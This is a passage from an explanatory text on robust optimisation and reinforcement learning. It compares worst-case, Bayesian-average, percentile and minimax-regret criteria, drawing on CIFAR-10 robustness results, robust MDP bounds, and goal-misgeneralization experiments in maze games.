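Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that common image collections do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If images from different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier can give any picture the class of the nearest image in the collection. It will label every image in the collection correctly, even after an opponent moves the image by up to r. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the usual attack can change each colour value by about 3% of its range, while the closest images from different classes differ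 by about 20% in at least one value. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these photographs, and Yang and colleagues blamed the trade-off on training methods.

But a developer has to find such a classifier from limited data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can create a trade-off even when the best possible classifier has none. In their example, a smooth curve is fitted to a few points on a staircase. Forcing the curve to be flat around each point, as robustness requires, can make it miss the overall slope between and beyond the points. More data would fix this, and the extra data can be unlabelled, because an ordinary classifier can label them before the developer trains a robust one on everything. On CIFAR-10, this gave higher accuracy than robust training on the labelled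 images alone, both with and without an attack, though ordinary training still did better on unaltered images.

Later work narrowed the gap further. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports about 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74% under a standard set of attacks. The best ordinary classifiers score close to 100% on unaltered images but almost 0% under attack. The paper also estimates that human accuracy on the attacked images would level off at around 90%, because some of them no longer match their labels. The uncertainty set therefore includes images that have been given the wrong label, and part of the loss in average performance comes from protecting against changes that should alter the answer. These images also weaken the argument from distances, which compares only the photographs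 in the collection and not the altered images between them.

### When there is little to gain

For sequential decisions, a planner can sometimes tell in advance that robust optimisation isn't worth the trouble. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a bound for problems in which only the long-run average reward per step matters. Suppose the opponent can move at most a share σ of the probability at each step, and let H be the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward. Moving probability from the best next state to the worst then costs at most σH per step, so for some nominally optimal policy

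nominal optimum − σH ≤ its worst case ≤ best possible worst case ≤ nominal optimum.

If the nominal optimum is 1 per step, σ is 0.01 and H is 5, this policy earns at least 0.95 per step in its worst case. No robust policy can improve on that by more than 0.05. For a robot that cannot get up after a fall, H is much larger, and the same error in the probabilities could reduce the reward substantially.

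The set can also be so large that the probabilities stop mattering. If relative entropy limits the set, the opponent can make an outcome of nominal probability p certain once the limit reaches log(1/p). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) points out that when the limit is high enough to make the rarest possible outcome certain, the task becomes a worst-path problem, in which the planner must treat the most harmful possible sequence of events as certain. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, this happens at a limit of 4.6. Even a limit of 1 lets the opponent raise that probability from 1% to 36% at every step.

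### Returns as the uncertainty set grows

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) measures the trade-off in a small game. Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action, and each risky choice raises the chance that they all fall into a trap. If all four take the risk, that chance is 60% in the nominal environment and 100% in a shifted one. The researchers trained agents with uncertainty sets of different sizes, where a size of zero means ordinary training, then tested them in both environments without further training.

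| Size of set in training | Return in the nominal environment | Return in the shifted environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

A set of size 0.2 lowers the nominal return by 0.028 and raises the shifted return by 0.217. A planner who expects one of these two environments should accept this trade if she thinks the probability of the shift is more than about 11%. However, each row is based on only three training runs, and the nominal returns vary by far more than 0.028, so the nominal loss is much less certain than the gain under the shift. In a second test with more episodes, a set of size 0.3 lowered the nominal return by 0.054.

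Above 0.2, neither column changes much, probably because the agents have already switched mostly to the safe action and a larger set doesn't change their behaviour.

Robust training may not be worthwhile when perturbations are small. In this game, the robust agents overtook the ordinary ones at a shift of about 0.1. In a different simulated problem, *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) found that all the robust policies were ahead only when the perturbation exceeded 0.6. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) varied the size of the set on a pole-balancing task. A set of size 0.6 raised returns under perturbation by between 30% and 160% compared with one of size 0.2, and the gains levelled off between 0.4 and 0.6.

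A large set can also make performance worse everywhere. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with a relative-entropy limit of 1, then changed the robots' physical parameters at random. These are the returns for a one-legged hopping robot trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

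| Training | Parameters varied by up to 10% | Up to 30% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,083 | 562 | 416 |
| Limit fixed at 1 | 529 | 394 | 267 |
| Limit raised gradually | 1,280 | 654 | 474 |

With the limit fixed at 1, the robot did worse than the ordinary one even under the large changes it was trained to handle. An exactly optimal robust policy would do at least as well as the ordinary policy in the worst case over its uncertainty set, so either the tests fell outside the set or the training failed to find a good robust policy. Satheesh and colleagues attribute the result to pessimistic value estimates, which can slow or destabilise learning. With a different algorithm, DDPG, the same fixed limit gave higher average returns than ordinary training at every level of variation. The poor performance therefore came from combining the limit with the first algorithm, not from the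 limit alone. *DR-SAC* (2025) likewise reports a robust method that performed poorly even in the nominal environment. The loss in average performance measured in an experiment can thus include the effect of poor learning as well as the unavoidable loss from making a policy robust.

The gradual method starts with a small limit and raises it towards 1. It sets the pace by estimating how fast the worst-case value falls as the limit rises. For a single step, this rate is the multiplier θ from Hansen and Sargent's constraint problem. Over a whole run, the method multiplies the average θ by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. When the worst-case value would fall steeply, the method raises the limit slowly or even lowers it, which gives the agent time to improve first.

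### How robust training can raise the nominal return

In the table, the gradual method beat ordinary training even when the parameters varied by only 10%, though the confidence intervals overlap. As with Pinto and colleagues' adversarially trained robots, ordinary training had probably failed to find the best policy for the original robot. It may have settled on a gait that worked only from a few familiar positions. Disturbances push the robot into other positions, where it has to learn to recover, and this can also improve its performance when there are no disturbances.

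A robust policy can also outperform the nominally optimal one in the ordinary environment, because the nominal model is only an estimate of that environment. In the example of the boxes of gold coins, the maximin choice looked worse on the labels but held more coins. The uncertainty set worked like shrinkage, discounting the estimates most likely to be too high.

### Averages and percentiles

Bayesian averaging is one of several alternatives to planning purely for the worst case. It uses the same formula as domain randomisation, but takes the models' probabilities from the planner's beliefs. In the winter example, the firm chooses the fast plan if all three winters are equally likely. As the chance of a severe winter rises, with mild and normal winters still equally likely, the firm switches to the mixed plan at 42% and the cautious plan at 67%. Averaging also counts the benefit of learning,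 which maximin with the standard uncertainty sets usually does not.

The percentile criterion ignores a chosen share of the worst models. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, ask for the highest value *y* that the policy reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

max over π and *y* of *y*, subject to Pr[ V(π, *m*) ≥ *y* ] ≥ 1 − ε.

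The probability here is the planner's belief about which model is true. If the firm wants 90% confidence, it cannot ignore any of the three winters and chooses the cautious plan, which guarantees 45. If 60% is enough, it chooses the fast plan, which earns at least 80 in two winters out of three. The criterion does not depend on how bad the ignored cases are, so at 60% the firm would still choose the fast plan if a severe winter cost it 1,000. The criterion can also be hard to compute. Delage and Mannor found efficient methods for some kinds of uncertainty, such as normally distributed rewards, but showed that the problem is intractable for others.

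### Minimax regret and the mouse that went to the corner

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each policy with the best one for the same environment:

min over π of max over *m* of [ max over π′ of V(π′, *m*) − V(π, *m*) ].

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, applied minimax regret to policies that learn to pursue the wrong goal. In one of their games, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes there does well. When the cheese is elsewhere, it still runs skilfully to the corner. The reward is correct in every maze, and the policy fails because the later mazes differ from the training ones.

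Training for a high average return can produce a policy that goes to the corner whether or not the cheese is there. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. Going to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, and ε is at least α, it may stop at this policy. If α is 1%, the policy could score within 0.01 of the best possible average in training and earn nothing in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner.

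In the basic version of the theory, the mouse sees the whole maze. One policy can then be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in every maze, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of mazes.

The experiments compared domain randomisation with methods in which an adversary selects mazes where the policy's estimated regret is high. To prevent the failure, domain randomisation needed the two goals to conflict in about 10% of the training mazes in two of the three games, and in about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods prevented it when the goals conflicted in 1% of the mazes. The most capable adversary could edit mazes and had access to the best possible score in each one. It prevented the failure in all three games at every positive share of conflicting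 mazes tested, down to 0.001%.

If the best achievable score is unknown, the adversary has to estimate it from the scores the agent has already achieved. In a game with keys and chests, this made one regret-based method do worse than randomisation. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the agent's estimated regret there was small and the adversary neglected those mazes.

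Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin can also lead to the wrong goal if some situations offer only low returns. If a wall cuts off the cheese in one maze, every policy earns 0 there, so all policies have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer the mouse that looks for cheese. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so the maze doesn't affect which policy minimax regret selects.

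The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see which environment it is in. The delivery firm has to choose before the winter begins, so no plan brings its maximum regret below 30. Regret also depends on options that the planner rejects. Suppose the firm considers a fourth plan, which earns 150 in a mild winter and nothing otherwise. The mixed plan's maximum regret rises from 30 to 80, while the fast plan's rises only to 50. To minimise its maximum regret, the firm should switch from the mixed plan to the fast one, even though it doesn't adopt the fourth.

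### What each criterion needs to know

Averaging makes most sense for a firm that faces many winters and can survive each of them, because its total profit will then follow the average. Averaging also accounts for disasters, as long as the payoffs include them. If a severe winter cost the fast plan 1,000, its average would fall to −273 and the firm would reject it. Averaging can also reveal the assumptions behind a choice. When there are finitely many environments, a classic result in Wald's theory states that every undominated policy is the best on average for some set of probabilities. (A policy is undominated if no other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere.) Someone who chooses the cautious plan is therefore acting as if severe winters were very likely, and Sims advised asking whether she believes they are.

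The better choice can depend on small probabilities that nobody knows. In the earlier example with a load limit of 9.9 or 10.1, choosing 10 over 9.5 was right only if the chance that the limit was 9.9 was below about 1 in 220. Establishing that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 660 comparable cases without a failure. Past experience can also mislead, because older policies may rarely have gone near the limit, while an optimised policy operates at or near it.

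Worst-case planning needs only the boundaries of the set. It suits problems where an attacker chooses the conditions, where the planner could not recover from a failure, or where the planner has to give a guarantee to people who disagree about the probabilities. An aircraft maker can show a regulator that a controller stays stable for every gain error up to 10% without either of them estimating how likely each error is. But the planner has to choose the right size for the set, and what works for one task may not work for another. Herremans and colleagues set the strength of their pessimistic model at 0.3 for a pendulum, 0.004 for a hopping robot and 0.001 for a walking robot.

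Minimax regret requires the same boundaries and the best achievable result in each environment. Finding that result can be as hard as finding a good policy. The percentile criterion requires probabilities, but an error in the far tail matters less if the tail lies within the share that the criterion ignores.

### When the environment lies outside the set

A robust policy's guarantee ends at the edge of its uncertainty set. Beyond that edge the policy can fail completely, as in the load-limit example, but it doesn't always. In the game with the trap, agents trained with a set of size 0.1 still earned 0.214 at a shift of 0.4, while ordinary agents earned 0.037. Two methods that protect against the same set can also behave differently beyond it. When the researchers trained agents with each method, using a set of size 0.3, and raised the shift to 0.5, an older method's return fell from 0.367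 to 0.156, while their own method's return fell much less.

Ben-Haim's method chooses the policy that tolerates the largest error in the best estimate, so the planner does not have to specify a set in advance. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method tests policies only near that estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, a policy can tolerate large errors around it and still fail in the real environment. The planner does learn how wrong her estimate can be before the policy fails, but she still has to judge whether a larger error is plausible.

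The environment may also differ in a way that the uncertainty set doesn't describe. Satheesh and colleagues designed their set to cover errors in how the robot moves, but they also tested the robots with noisy sensors. At the lowest noise level, the hopping robot trained with the fixed limit scored 39, against 465 for the ordinary one. That was less than a tenth of the ordinary robot's score, compared with about half under the mildest physical changes. The robot trained with a gradually rising limit scored 831 in the same test, although its training was also meant to protect against errors in movement, not in the sensors.
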